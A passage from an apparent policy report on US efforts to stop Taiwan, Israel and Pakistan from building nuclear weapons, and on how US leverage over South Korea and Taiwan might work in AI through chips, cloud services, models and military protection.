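Chiang accepted the basic demands in April. Taiwan ended the Dutch deal, closed its small reprocessing laboratory and suspended the reactor. Only a few people at the institute knew the real reason for the shutdown. Managers told the rest that it was routine maintenance.

The State Department's December 1977 message *The Taiwan Research Reactor* sets out the conditions for restarting the reactor, which show how much control a patron can obtain over a dependent ally's science. Taiwan would pay to ship the spent fuel wherever Washington chose. Until then, the IAEA would measure the fuel and seal it in dry storage, and the pond could hold no more than about fifty used fuel elements at once. The United States had reviewed the institute's research program item by item. It would allow no chemical analysis of used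 fuel until the two governments had agreed how to distinguish analysis from reprocessing, and it limited work on heavy-water reactors to studies and early designs. American officials would keep their "unlimited access" to every nuclear facility on the island.

Unger wanted to do more than apply pressure. He had heard of discontent among Taiwan's nuclear leaders and urged Washington to help the "moderates", including Cheng, who wanted American licenses for the country's first nuclear power plant. The embassy warned against complacency because Taiwan's security fears would remain an argument for a bomb.

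### Laser research and the pledge of September 1978

The next American team visited in July 1978 and concentrated on the Chungshan institute. Its director, General T'ang, did not want the visit and did not support his government's statements against nuclear weapons work. The team found research related to using lasers to enrich uranium and could not rule out similar work elsewhere.

Taiwan's secret 1977 agreement with the United States required it to end activities "involving or leading to weapons-useable materials", including the development of enrichment capabilities. The scientists could plausibly say that early laser research was not yet a capability. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance accepted in a letter to Chiang that Taiwan had not deliberately tried to get around the agreement. But in *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978), which contains the letter, the State Department insisted that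 any such work could contribute to enrichment and had to stop. It also complained that after fifteen months Taiwan had still not converted a laboratory designed to make plutonium metal. Vance warned that another case like the laser work would force Washington to consider ending all nuclear exports, and he linked the warning to a license that Taiwan's power company needed for new reactors.

Chiang, by then president, was angry. He told Unger that the United States should take his word, and complained that it treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Within a week he nevertheless sent Vance the strongest pledge so far, that Taiwan had "no intention whatsoever" of building a nuclear weapon or any other nuclear device. He also denied any research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production. A State Department briefing called the reply "highly reassuring"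 and found no evidence of a weapons program, but said some projects still needed close scrutiny.

Scholars disagree about whether threats or inspections did more to restrain Taiwan. Kogan (2013), in *Proliferation Among Friends*, argues that repeated threats to abandon Taiwan or cut off its civilian nuclear program did not change its determination to have the bomb, and that intrusive inspection and dismantlement stopped the work. In the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, David Albright and Andrea Stricker put more weight on leverage, arguing that Taiwan would have lost its closest ally, its reactor fuel and essential imports if it had defied Washington. The two views are compatible. Taiwan admitted the inspectors because it depended too heavily on the United States to refuse, and the inspectors told Washington what to demand next.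 Neither the threats nor the inspections removed the military's reason for wanting a bomb.

American policy was giving Taiwan more reason to want nuclear weapons, as Carter's plan to withdraw troops did in South Korea. In January 1979 the United States moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing, and its defense treaty with Taiwan was due to expire. At a defense symposium that month, a senior Taiwanese official argued against considerable opposition that Taiwan should develop nuclear weapons, saying "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". The American team that came in May found the nuclear institute's staff "highly cooperative" and apparently saw nothing suspicious.

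### What Beijing believed

China, which had the most to fear from a Taiwanese bomb, did not trust the American effort to prevent one. In the autumn of 1976, soon after Taiwan's first pledge, an Australian diplomat told Han Hsu of China's liaison office in Washington that the United States had acted vigorously to keep Taiwan from getting nuclear weapons. Han instead accused the United States of assisting Taiwan's program and said Beijing would hold it responsible if Taiwan acquired the bomb, according to Levin, in *PRC LO Comment on Taiwan Nuclear Development*.

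Burr says Han's comments may have been perfunctory, but a senior State Department official who read them called them "perturbing". The suspicion would have looked reasonable to Beijing. The United States had sold Taiwan power reactors, trained its scientists and even supplied a small amount of separated plutonium for experiments. It kept its protests secret, and China could not inspect the laboratories. According to Albright and Stricker, the United States and China later shared limited information about Taiwan's nuclear activities in private meetings, so Washington evidently came to think that Beijing needed some information.

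### Chang Hsien-yi

Taiwan revived the program in the 1980s in a form that was harder for visitors to recognize. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, the most powerful man in the military, ordered the nuclear institute to reach the point where it could produce weapons within three to six months. Taiwan's commanders thought they could hold out about that long against a Chinese attack. Albright and Stricker describe a largely "virtual" program, which relied on computer simulations and tests with conventional explosives because Taiwan had ruled out a nuclear test. The program also needed plutonium, so Taiwan began building a secret plant to separate it.

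Chang Hsien-yi was well placed to know the program's purpose. The government had sent him, an army officer, to the United States in the late 1960s to study nuclear science. He told Cheung that the students understood they were to learn skills for weapons work, although their written instructions did not mention it. After earning a doctorate in Tennessee, he returned to Taiwan in 1977, led development of computer codes for simulating nuclear explosions and rose to be deputy director of the nuclear institute. Because Taiwan depended on American training, the CIA had been able to approach him early. In 1969 or 1970, while he was at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a caller who claimed to represent a nuclear power company offered him lunch. Chang declined, and learned only years later that the man was from the CIA.

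His accounts of how he became an informant differ. In an oral history, he said that the CIA contacted him in 1982 and gave him a polygraph test, as Lo and Chung report in *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*. He told Cheung that the CIA approached him during a trip to the United States in 1980 and that he became a regular informant in 1984. In both accounts, he met CIA officers every few months near a night market in Taipei. They asked him what the government was buying for the weapons project and what officials had said in meetings. They also had him check intelligence from other sources and asked for photographs of sensitive documents.

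Chang says he acted because he feared that a Taiwanese bomb would provoke China to attack. He says the 1986 Chernobyl disaster strengthened his resolve. Some people in Taiwan still consider him a traitor who had no right to decide the question alone.

Chang was probably not the only inside source. Burr writes that the CIA recruited more than one agent within Taiwan's nuclear research establishment. Albright and Stricker find that, contrary to common belief, Chang was not an American spy in the 1970s, and they infer that someone else was probably informing the United States then.

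Chang added evidence of the work's purpose. Albright told Cheung that Taiwan's cover stories were "unbelievably good" and that American officials did not know how to break through them. Taiwan could tell inspectors that a laboratory served the power industry, or that a computer program had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Chang had worked on the codes and could explain what they simulated. In Albright's judgment, he gave Washington evidence that Taiwan "couldn't deny", which may be what Unger lacked in 1977.

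Taiwan's earlier promises made this evidence more useful. Because Taiwan had agreed to give up all reprocessing, the Americans needed only to show that the plant existed, not that anyone had ordered a bomb.

### The shutdown in 1988

American officials believed that Taiwanese intelligence could identify Chang if the United States confronted Taiwan with such specific information, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*. The CIA therefore got him out in January 1988. A company registered in the United States provided a work visa as cover, and he flew to Seattle through Hong Kong with a new passport. His wife traveled separately through Japan.

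Taiwan's politics also affected the timing. Chiang Ching-kuo was close to death, and Taiwan was moving from martial law to elections. Albright and Stricker write that the Reagan administration feared Hau would seize control and order the production of weapons. Chiang died that January, and American officials took their demands to his successor, the reformer Lee Teng-hui.

Soon afterward, American officials visited the nuclear institute and found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling radioactive fuel. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there, but Burr notes that the facility violated Taiwan's earlier understandings with Washington. The Reagan administration insisted that Taiwan dismantle it, shut down the Canadian reactor and sign another memorandum renouncing weapons research. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that by March Taiwan had closed the reactor and stopped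 building the secret plutonium plant. Workers filled the plant with concrete, using fifty trucks and most of the concrete the island produced that day. Taiwan also handed over its heavy water, and the United States removed most of the used reactor fuel over the next few years.

Chang's success is the best argument in either Asian case for relying on an inside source. But he worked alongside two inspection systems that had been in Taiwan for years, and without them Washington would have had only his testimony to weigh against the word of Taiwan's president. The IAEA had played a "vital role" in uncovering the secret activities of the 1970s, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997). American inspections had led to the 1977 agreement, which defined what Taiwan could not do and gave American officials the right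 to enter its facilities. They used that right to see the hot cell in 1988, and by then they had already worked out with Taiwan how to seal and ship its fuel.

The inspectors had not prevented the revival. ISCAP (2014), the panel that rules on disputes over secret US documents, lists a declassified paper from May 1986 about nuclear discussions and a visit to the Chungshan institute. American officials were therefore still dealing directly with the military laboratory a year after Hau's order. Several other titles on the list remain classified, and the public record does not show how much Washington knew from Chang by then or why it waited until 1988 to act.

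## Israel and Pakistan: dependent partners that built the bomb

Israel and Pakistan both took American aid and weapons, and both built nuclear bombs anyway. South Korea and Taiwan had backed down when the United States knew what they were doing, had something to withhold and was willing to withhold it. With Israel and Pakistan, the United States usually lacked the knowledge, the leverage or the will, and by the time it had all three, the bomb already existed.

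### The discovery of Dimona

Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion began planning Israel's nuclear program in 1955. In 1957 France secretly agreed to help Israel build a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, and in 1959 Norway agreed to sell Israel heavy water. The French deal also covered an underground plant, six stories deep, for separating plutonium. Very few people in France or Israel knew about the plant.

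The United States learned of the reactor from people who happened to talk about it. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) recounts that in the summer of 1960 an Israeli oil executive mentioned it to an American businessman, who told the embassy in Tel Aviv. Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer from the University of Michigan, learned more while visiting Israel that autumn. When the American ambassador flew near the site in a helicopter and asked what it was, his Israeli host improvised and said it was a textile plant.

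By then Israel had been digging for about two years. A CIA review found that parts of the intelligence community had had revealing information since April 1958, according to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*. Cohen and Burr think that if Washington had discovered the project earlier, it might have been able to stop it by pressing France and Norway, much as it later worked through South Korea's suppliers.

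In December 1960 a joint intelligence committee correctly reported that Dimona would include a separation plant. Burr and Cohen (2024) point out in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* that, for most of the decade, every later estimate historians have found treated the plant as an open question. Nobody has explained why the finding disappeared, but perhaps too few officials had seen it.

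### What the American visitors missed

President John F. Kennedy wanted American scientists to inspect Dimona. In April 1963 his ambassador asked for full access twice a year, but Ben-Gurion offered annual visits like those Israel had already allowed, according to Brubeck (1963), in *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*. In *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, Cohen and Burr (2025) count eight visits by American teams between 1961 and 1969.

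Israel decided how much American teams saw at its Dimona reactor. In late 1964 the State Department asked for two days on site, the reactor's operating records, independent measurements and the right to trace any plutonium. Ben-Gurion's successor, Levi Eshkol, refused, saying the Americans were guests and not inspectors. Cohen and Burr (2021) report in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* that Washington did not push back. The next team had ten hours at Dimona, and the Israelis ended the visit before the team had been inside every building.

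In 1967 the visitors asked to wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material, a technique that later helped expose South Korea's plutonium experiment. The Israelis replied that the original terms ruled out instruments, photographs and sampling. The visitors also asked whether the French company Saint-Gobain was designing a reprocessing plant for Israel. The Israelis said no, according to the team's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967). In fact Saint-Gobain had already supplied Israel with one, and it later agreed to sell one to South Korea.

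Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. Anonymous Israeli sources told the journalist Seymour Hersh that the staff even built a fake control room. In 1965 the director told the Americans that the used fuel would probably go back to France, but Israel kept and reprocessed it. The visitors also too readily believed that Dimona was a training center for a future nuclear power industry, although this would have been an odd investment for a small country that had not yet approved a plan for nuclear power.

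Israeli informants came closer to the truth. In February 1967 they told the embassy that Israel had a separation plant at Dimona or would soon finish one, that the reactor had run at full capacity, and that Israel could have a bomb in six to eight weeks. Thomas Hughes, head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, could neither prove nor disprove this. Some of the information apparently came from a committee of professors who campaigned against Israeli nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Developments*, Hughes considered them biased and outside the government's inner circle, but thought they might have colleagues or relatives at Dimona and recommended cultivating them. He also warned that the previous year's inspection was out of date, because Israel had had time to install a small plant without visible construction.

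The team that visited in April nevertheless reported that no reprocessing plant was "in existence or under construction". It is unclear whether the team knew of Hughes's memo. About a month later, as war with its Arab neighbors approached, Israel assembled two or three nuclear devices.

The informants, not the scientists who toured the site, had been right about the plant. Hughes had no way to know this at the time, because the informants had an obvious motive to exaggerate. Inspections on Israel's terms may have been worse than none, because each clean report made the informants less believable. The State Department also hoped to reassure Egypt with the findings, so it risked passing Israel's deception on to a country that Israel's bomb threatened.

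### The bargain of 1969

By the end of 1968, senior American officials believed that Israel had nuclear weapons or very nearly had them. The United States had also gained leverage over Israel, because France, long Israel's main arms supplier, had imposed an embargo in 1967 and Israel wanted American F-4 Phantom jets.

Paul Warnke, who negotiated the sale for the Pentagon, tried to make it conditional on Israel signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also sought to clarify Israel's promise not to be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Warnke said having all the parts of a bomb would break the promise, but Ambassador Yitzhak Rabin said only a test or a public announcement would. President Lyndon Johnson told Warnke to back off, and in the final letters each government kept its own definition, according to Burr and Cohen (2014).

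The argument resumed under President Richard Nixon. The Pentagon wanted to press Israel hard from the start, while the State Department preferred to begin with persuasion. Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard warned that doing nothing would mean joining "a conspiracy with Israel". But Nixon would not withhold the Phantom jets, so Packard and a State Department colleague had nothing to threaten Rabin with when they questioned him about the program in July.

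Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir on September 26, 1969, and no record of their conversation has surfaced. Later documents suggest that she promised not to test or declare a weapon and that Nixon agreed to stop pressing, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). In February 1970, Rabin told National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger that Israel would not sign the treaty. The White House then ended the visits to Dimona without telling the lower-level officials who were still trying to schedule one.

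Kissinger thought it might already be too late to stop Israel. He wrote that public knowledge of an Israeli bomb was "almost as dangerous as possession itself", because a secret weapon would disturb the region less. This policy was defensible, but it meant the United States had to keep its ally's secret. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence agencies were convinced it did. A country relying on Washington to report violations by American allies would not have learned about the bomb.

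Until about 1967, the United States' main problem was that it knew too little about Israel's program, partly because it would not fight for proper inspections. In 1969 it had the knowledge and considerable leverage, but Nixon chose not to use them. Withholding the jets might have brought Israel into the treaty or limited its arsenal, but Israel's scientists would have kept the knowledge they had gained.

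### Pakistan's aid, lost and restored

Pakistan wanted a bomb because of India, which had defeated it in a 1971 war and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked in the Dutch enrichment industry, built a network of buyers in Europe and North America. They sought parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The centrifuges went to a plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad.

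Those purchases exposed the project. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter suspended aid to Pakistan under the Symington Amendment, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). The amendment, passed in 1976, barred aid to countries that were outside the treaty and enriched uranium for weapons. The United States now knew about the project and was willing to act, but it had been giving Pakistan too little aid for the suspension to do much harm, and work at Kahuta continued.

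The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Pakistan became the United States' supply route to the Afghan resistance. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". In December 1981 Congress allowed the president to exempt Pakistan from the Symington Amendment if he judged it to be in the national interest, as the former senator Larry Pressler writes in *Neighbours in Arms*. President Ronald Reagan then resumed aid on a much larger scale.

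American aid should have increased Washington's leverage over Pakistan, but the war in Afghanistan gave Pakistan leverage of its own. In 1986 Australian and British diplomats suggested that if the aid stopped, Pakistan would try to reach a deal over Afghanistan, presumably with Moscow.

American intelligence on the program was good. In 1982 Reagan's envoy Vernon Walters told Zia that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's nuclear purchases, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Zia later agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent, enough for reactor fuel but far below weapons grade. In August 1987 Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost told him that enrichment at Kahuta had gone above 90 percent. Zia laughed this off and said the Americans would have to take his word. Pakistan had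 already rejected independent checks as an intrusion on its sovereignty.

A month before that conversation, American authorities had arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy special steel for centrifuges and beryllium for bombs and had offered a customs official a bribe. Another law, the Solarz Amendment, required Washington to cut off aid to governments that smuggled such goods out of the United States. Kenneth Adelman, head of the US arms control agency, wanted Reagan to apply it. The State Department worried that a quarrel with Pakistan would weaken Reagan's position in talks with the Soviets on Afghanistan, and the aid continued.

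### The Pressler Amendment and the cutoff of 1990

Under the Pressler Amendment of 1985, the president had to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. A country can make weapons-grade uranium and shape the parts of a bomb without assembling them, so "possess" left as much room for argument as "introduce" had with Israel. According to *Certification on Pakistan* (Adelman, 1987), Secretary of State George Shultz recommended certifying Pakistan in November 1987, four months after Pervez's arrest. Reagan followed the recommendation.

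The amendment may have been little threat to Pakistan while the war lasted. A Pakistani nuclear historian argues in Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* (2017) that Islamabad accepted it as the only way to keep the aid, and that the Americans signalled that Pakistan would get its certificate for as long as the aid package ran. On this account, the amendment let Congress keep paying while appearing to set a limit.

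Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush could no longer certify Pakistan, and most aid stopped. When Pressler spoke in the Senate five years later, Pakistan still had not received the 28 F-16 fighters it had ordered (Congressional Record, 1995).

In talks about restoring certification, American negotiators asked Pakistan to destroy its bomb cores. A British diplomatic file, *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), records that Pakistan had acted on two other American conditions but refused this one for domestic political reasons. Reginald Bartholomew, a senior State Department official, offered to help with political cover. Pakistan kept the cores and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

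For most of the 1980s, therefore, the United States knew what Pakistan was doing and chose not to act. By 1990 it was willing to act and had more to withhold than in 1979. But it was asking Pakistan to give up a weapon it already had, which is much harder than persuading a government not to buy a plant.

### What wider comparisons show

Four countries are too few to show how often leverage works, and counting more cases can mislead because of what social scientists call a selection effect. A government that depends on the United States and takes its threats seriously may never start a weapons program, which leaves no success to record. Suppose ten governments want a bomb. American threats deter the eight that depend most on American trade, and the other two go ahead despite sanctions. A count of sanctions alone would include the two failures and miss the eight governments that never tried.

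Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of American sanctions deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programs. He analyzed countries' nuclear decisions from 1950 to 2000, compiled a list of American sanctions, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. By the late 1970s, Congress had written penalties into law and Washington had begun to impose them. Miller finds that dependent countries were less likely to start programs after that. Most countries that still did were isolated from the United States, and sanctions seldom stopped them. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programs before the threat was clear, so they could misjudge the penalties they would face.

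The effect of sanctions is hard to separate from other changes in the same years, such as wider membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tighter export controls. So few countries have ever started a nuclear weapons program that a handful of cases can sway the statistics. But Miller gives a good reason not to read too much into Carter's failure with Pakistan, since threats may have worked best where the United States never had to carry them out. Such deterrence depends on allies knowing the rules in advance. No American law specifies which AI projects would make an ally lose chips or protection, although the June 2026 order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models showed how abruptly Washington can cut off access.

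Scholars also disagree about which threats work. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gene Gerzhoy used archival records to study West Germany, which explored joint nuclear weapons work with France and Italy in the late 1950s and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. He concludes that the United States restrained West Germany by threatening to withdraw military protection and promising to continue it if West Germany complied. The threat was powerful because West Germany could not have held off the Soviet army alone.

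Alexander Lanoszka (2018) is more skeptical in *Atomic Assurance*, which examines West Germany, Japan and South Korea in depth and five other allies more briefly. He finds that coercion mattered less than many scholars suppose, and that American troops on an ally's soil did much to make it feel safe without a bomb. He also finds that an ally is harder to stop once it has started a program, and that a patron is best able to stop one when the ally depends on it economically and technologically. This fits South Korea, which gave way when its reactor deals were at risk. The finding about dependence is also the more useful one for AI, because a threat to withhold chips is easier to believe than a threat to abandon an ally over a computer program.

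Jeffrey Taliaferro's *Defending Frenemies* (2019) tries to explain why American presidents pressed some partners and accommodated others, by comparing policy toward Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. He argues that presidents cared more about containing the Soviet Union than about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. In his account, they tended to accommodate an ally when the regional balance of power was unfavorable and the danger seemed close, and had more freedom to press it when the balance was better and the danger more distant. Opposition in Congress could push them into a mixture of the two. Reagan's policy on Pakistan fits this well. Because the theory uses several factors to explain only four countries, it could fit almost any outcome. Changes within a single case test it better. Pakistan lost its American aid before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, got it back during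 the war and lost it again afterward.

### Would Washington still object?

American officials had at least agreed in principle that allies should not have nuclear weapons. Some experts now favor "friendly proliferation", in which the United States would allow or even help certain allies to get them. For *Friendly Proliferation*, Chevreuil (2026) interviewed 42 experts at American think tanks and universities. Half said views of the idea in their circles were negative, four said they were clearly positive, and another fifteen said they were mixed or becoming more positive.

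Supporters of letting allies build nuclear weapons argue that this would complicate Chinese and Russian war plans and let the United States bring forces home or concentrate on China. A nuclear-armed South Korea or Poland might also deter an attack more convincingly than a distant ally that would have to risk its own cities to defend them. Some regional specialists dislike the idea but doubt that the United States can keep demanding restraint if allies no longer believe its promises to protect them.

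Toby Dalton of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the United States would be in more danger if its allies built nuclear weapons. In *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, Dalton (2026) argues that a nuclear-armed Japan in a clash with China would still expect American help, and that China would still plan to strike American forces in the region. Allies with their own bombs might take greater risks and listen less to Washington. They might also stop being allies. Dalton's example is Pakistan, whose program the United States overlooked for the sake of the Afghan war and which later became a source of nuclear technology for North Korea, Iran and Libya.

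Much of the disagreement depends on whether the alliances will last. Dalton's warning about being drawn into a war is strongest if American troops stay, while many supporters of allied bombs want those troops to leave. But an ally would need years to build a usable arsenal, and an enemy would have strong reason to attack before the arsenal was ready. Chevreuil's interviewees who defended the current policy thought the United States would have to protect the ally for at least a decade while it built one, which would use up much of the hoped-for savings.

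Official policy has not changed. Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, once wrote that the balance of power against China should sometimes come before nonproliferation, but in office he has said the United States would "strenuously oppose" new nuclear states, particularly in Europe. Thirty of the 42 experts thought Washington was unlikely to adopt friendly proliferation formally. Seven thought it might quietly tolerate an ally's bomb, as Nixon did. Twenty-three thought the United States was already abandoning its refusal to let allies enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, a policy it applied to South Korea in the 1970s.

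American law still requires sanctions on a country that breaks nuclear safeguards or tests a device, even if it is an ally. Pakistan's experience suggests that such laws bind a president only while Congress wants them to, since Congress made an exception for Pakistan less than three years after Carter's cutoff. Four of Chevreuil's interviewees thought that an ally set on having a bomb should finish it without asking permission and leave Washington to accept it.

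## South Korea and Taiwan in AI: who depends on whom

In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan bought American reactors and fuel, and made almost nothing that the American nuclear industry needed. In AI they are suppliers as well as customers. Nvidia, the California company that designs most of the world's AI chips, pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them and buys most of their memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Customers in both places buy some of the finished chips.

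### Nvidia's chips in South Korea and Taiwan

In October 2025, Nvidia announced that South Korea would install more than 260,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training (Nvidia, 2025). The government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai would each get 50,000, and the cloud arm of Naver, a large Korean internet company, would get 60,000, according to *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (Nam, 2026).

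The government has received well under its 50,000 chips. The Asia Business Daily's *Initial Batch of Nvidia GPUs Arrives in Korea* reports that the first chips, part of a batch of 13,000, arrived in December 2025 and went to the cloud companies Naver, Kakao and NHN. On November 9, 2026, a vice minister said that 10,000 chips bought with the 2025 supplementary budget were in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). A few days later, the science minister said the government had "secured" capacity equal to about 21,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips and expected the rest by early 2027. "Secured" may include chips on order, so 10,000 is the safer count of chips in use. Neither figure includes the 210,000 chips promised to companies.

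The whole package is small by American standards. According to Dataconomy, a Korean presidential secretary said that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had put the American total at about 20 million GPUs and South Korea's at 300,000. The South Korean figure evidently included the promised chips. A B200 has a little over twice the performance of an H100, so 260,000 B200s would match about 600,000 H100s, or two-fifths of the computing power already installed at the Colossus 2 data center.

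South Korea's investment plans would make it much more dependent on American companies. In July 2026 it announced $919 billion of investment in data centers, with 8.4 gigawatts of capacity due by 2029 and 18.4 by 2035. SK Group has committed to filling two gigawatts with Nvidia's Rubin chips. Kan, Wang and Patel identified active sites for about half of the first phase and consider the schedule aggressive but achievable (*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, 2026). They expect South Korea to sell much of the capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI, but the government could redirect some of it to Korean models later.

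Private decisions matter as well as government ones. Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, and Elon Musk wrote that many of Nvidia's supply deals had been handshake agreements with Huang and that some would now be lost. The Korean ministry met Nvidia the next day and said the pledges stood. Nam quotes an unnamed industry official who thought verbal commitments might need review.

Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips but has no right to keep them, because Nvidia owns the designs and chooses the buyers. In May 2025 Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn and Taiwan's government announced a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips, which Taiwan has to buy like anyone else. In an extreme dispute, Taiwan's government could seize finished chips at the factory, which no other customer could do.

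### American cloud services

A company that does not own chips can rent them by the hour from a cloud provider. The Korean competition authority found that three American companies had about four-fifths of South Korea's cloud market in 2021. Amazon had 62.1%, Microsoft 12.0% and Google 6.5%, while the Korean company Naver had 7.0%. The figures appear in Korea's submission to the OECD's *Competition in the Provision of Cloud Computing Services* (2025).

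A more recent estimate, from the research company IDC, is far lower. It gave Amazon 22.0% of Korean public cloud revenue in 2024, ahead of Samsung SDS with 11.3% and Microsoft with 9.6%, according to Digital Today. The estimates probably differ because they measure different markets, not because Amazon lost two-thirds of its share in three years. The competition authority counted only rented computing and platforms for building software, as sold by 16 companies, while IDC probably also included finished software that customers use online. The older figure is therefore more relevant to AI training. A 2024 survey of Korean online service companies also suggests that Amazon still leads, since 60.2% of those using a cloud used Amazon's, according to The Asia Business Daily's *8 out of 10 Value-Added Telecom Operators Say "Difficulty in Data Utilization"*.

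Cloud customers find it hard to switch providers. Four-fifths of the companies that the competition authority surveyed spent more than 60% of their cloud budget with one provider. Providers charge customers to move data out but not in, and software written for one cloud often needs redesigning to run on another.

The Korean government has kept more of its own computing at home, but that is changing. LG Uplus has followed Samsung SDS in selling Amazon's cloud to public institutions (Kim, 2026, *Following Samsung SDS, LG Uplus Also Targets the AWS Public Sector Market*). South Korea's intelligence service also plans to let public-sector cloud providers keep the "control plane" abroad (Han, 2026, ZDNet Korea). The control plane is the software that creates, configures and shuts down a customer's machines. If it is abroad, the host country's government may be able to interrupt the service without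 touching the Korean data center.

Bae Sung-jun, a Naver Cloud executive, argued at a forum in October 2026 that South Korea cannot avoid foreign chips and models but should keep control over how its systems run. He said cloud operations are harder to acquire quickly than chips or buildings (Choi 2026, iNews24). Naver would profit if the government agreed with him. His slides also listed the combined share of foreign providers in 2021 as 62.1%, but in the official study that was Amazon's share alone.

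Amazon and Google run data centers in Taiwan for cloud customers, but these American operators control the service regardless of where the machines are.

### Korean and Taiwanese models

South Korea depends less on American models than on American chips. Fifteen groups entered the government's contest to build a national model, and five won places in August 2025. The government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100 chips for the teams that lacked computers and spent about $45 million on data. Kan and colleagues put the contest's total budget at about $350 million. The government originally planned to pick two winners at the end of 2026.

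The organizers have been strict about independence. They disqualified Naver because its model processed images and sound with components from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver said that it had its own components and could swap them in at any time.

Motif, the startup that lost its place in the contest in August 2026 despite having the best benchmark scores, shows how little a useful model can cost. It had fewer than 30 employees and 768 B200 chips. Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for its model, including experiments, cost about $15 million. In September, they judged the model the best open one from outside China. They also heard that the contest's expert reviewers feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad.

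Taiwan's TAIDE was built from an American open-weight model, and Taiwan can keep using the copy it has. Neither South Korea nor Taiwan has a model that matches the best American ones, so businesses that want those must rent access from American companies. The US government can revoke that access, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### Design software and military protection

Engineers design advanced chips with specialized software that lays out and tests billions of transistors before manufacturing begins. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the US-based software unit of Germany's Siemens have about three-quarters of the world market. Samsung, TSMC's customers and Korean chip startups rely on this kind of software. The United States could withhold it, but this would be a clumsy way to punish Taiwan, because TSMC's production for Nvidia depends on the same software.

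Protection against invasion remains the largest benefit either ally gets from the United States. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea under a 1953 defense treaty, and a law Congress passed in December 2025 restricts spending on any cut below that number. Taiwan has had no defense treaty with the United States since 1980. It depends on American weapons and on the possibility that American forces would come to its aid, which Washington has not firmly promised. A threat to abandon South Korea would meet resistance in Congress, while a president could make Taiwan feel less safe just by delaying an arms sale.

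### What the United States needs from them

Taiwan dominates the production of leading-edge chips, which have the smallest and most efficient transistors. Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association estimated in 2021 that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and South Korea had the other 8%. Taiwan's share is lower now that TSMC has a working factory in Arizona. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips made there, but such wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory.

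The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung made roughly four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025. The American company Micron made most of the rest, largely at plants in Japan and Taiwan. High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked vertically and placed beside the AI processor, which can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers. Nvidia's competitors need this memory too, so switching to another American chip designer would not get around a shortage.

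*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between countries where a supplier has its headquarters and countries where it has its factories, and warns that neither a headquarters nor a factory establishes government control of the supplier. SK Hynix's managers want to keep Nvidia's business, and TSMC's relationship with Nvidia is informal enough that, according to Huang, the companies had no formal legal contract after about 30 years and hundreds of billions of dollars of trade. A government can still restrict exports, and a company that objects must obey or go to court.

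### An exchange of threats

Suppose Washington discovers a South Korean military AI project it dislikes in January 2027 and tells Seoul the government will get no more Nvidia chips until the project stops. If about 29,000 of the 50,000 chips are still undelivered, they might be worth $1 billion, assuming a rough guess of $35,000 each. Nvidia could probably sell them to another buyer, so the threat by itself would cost the United States little.

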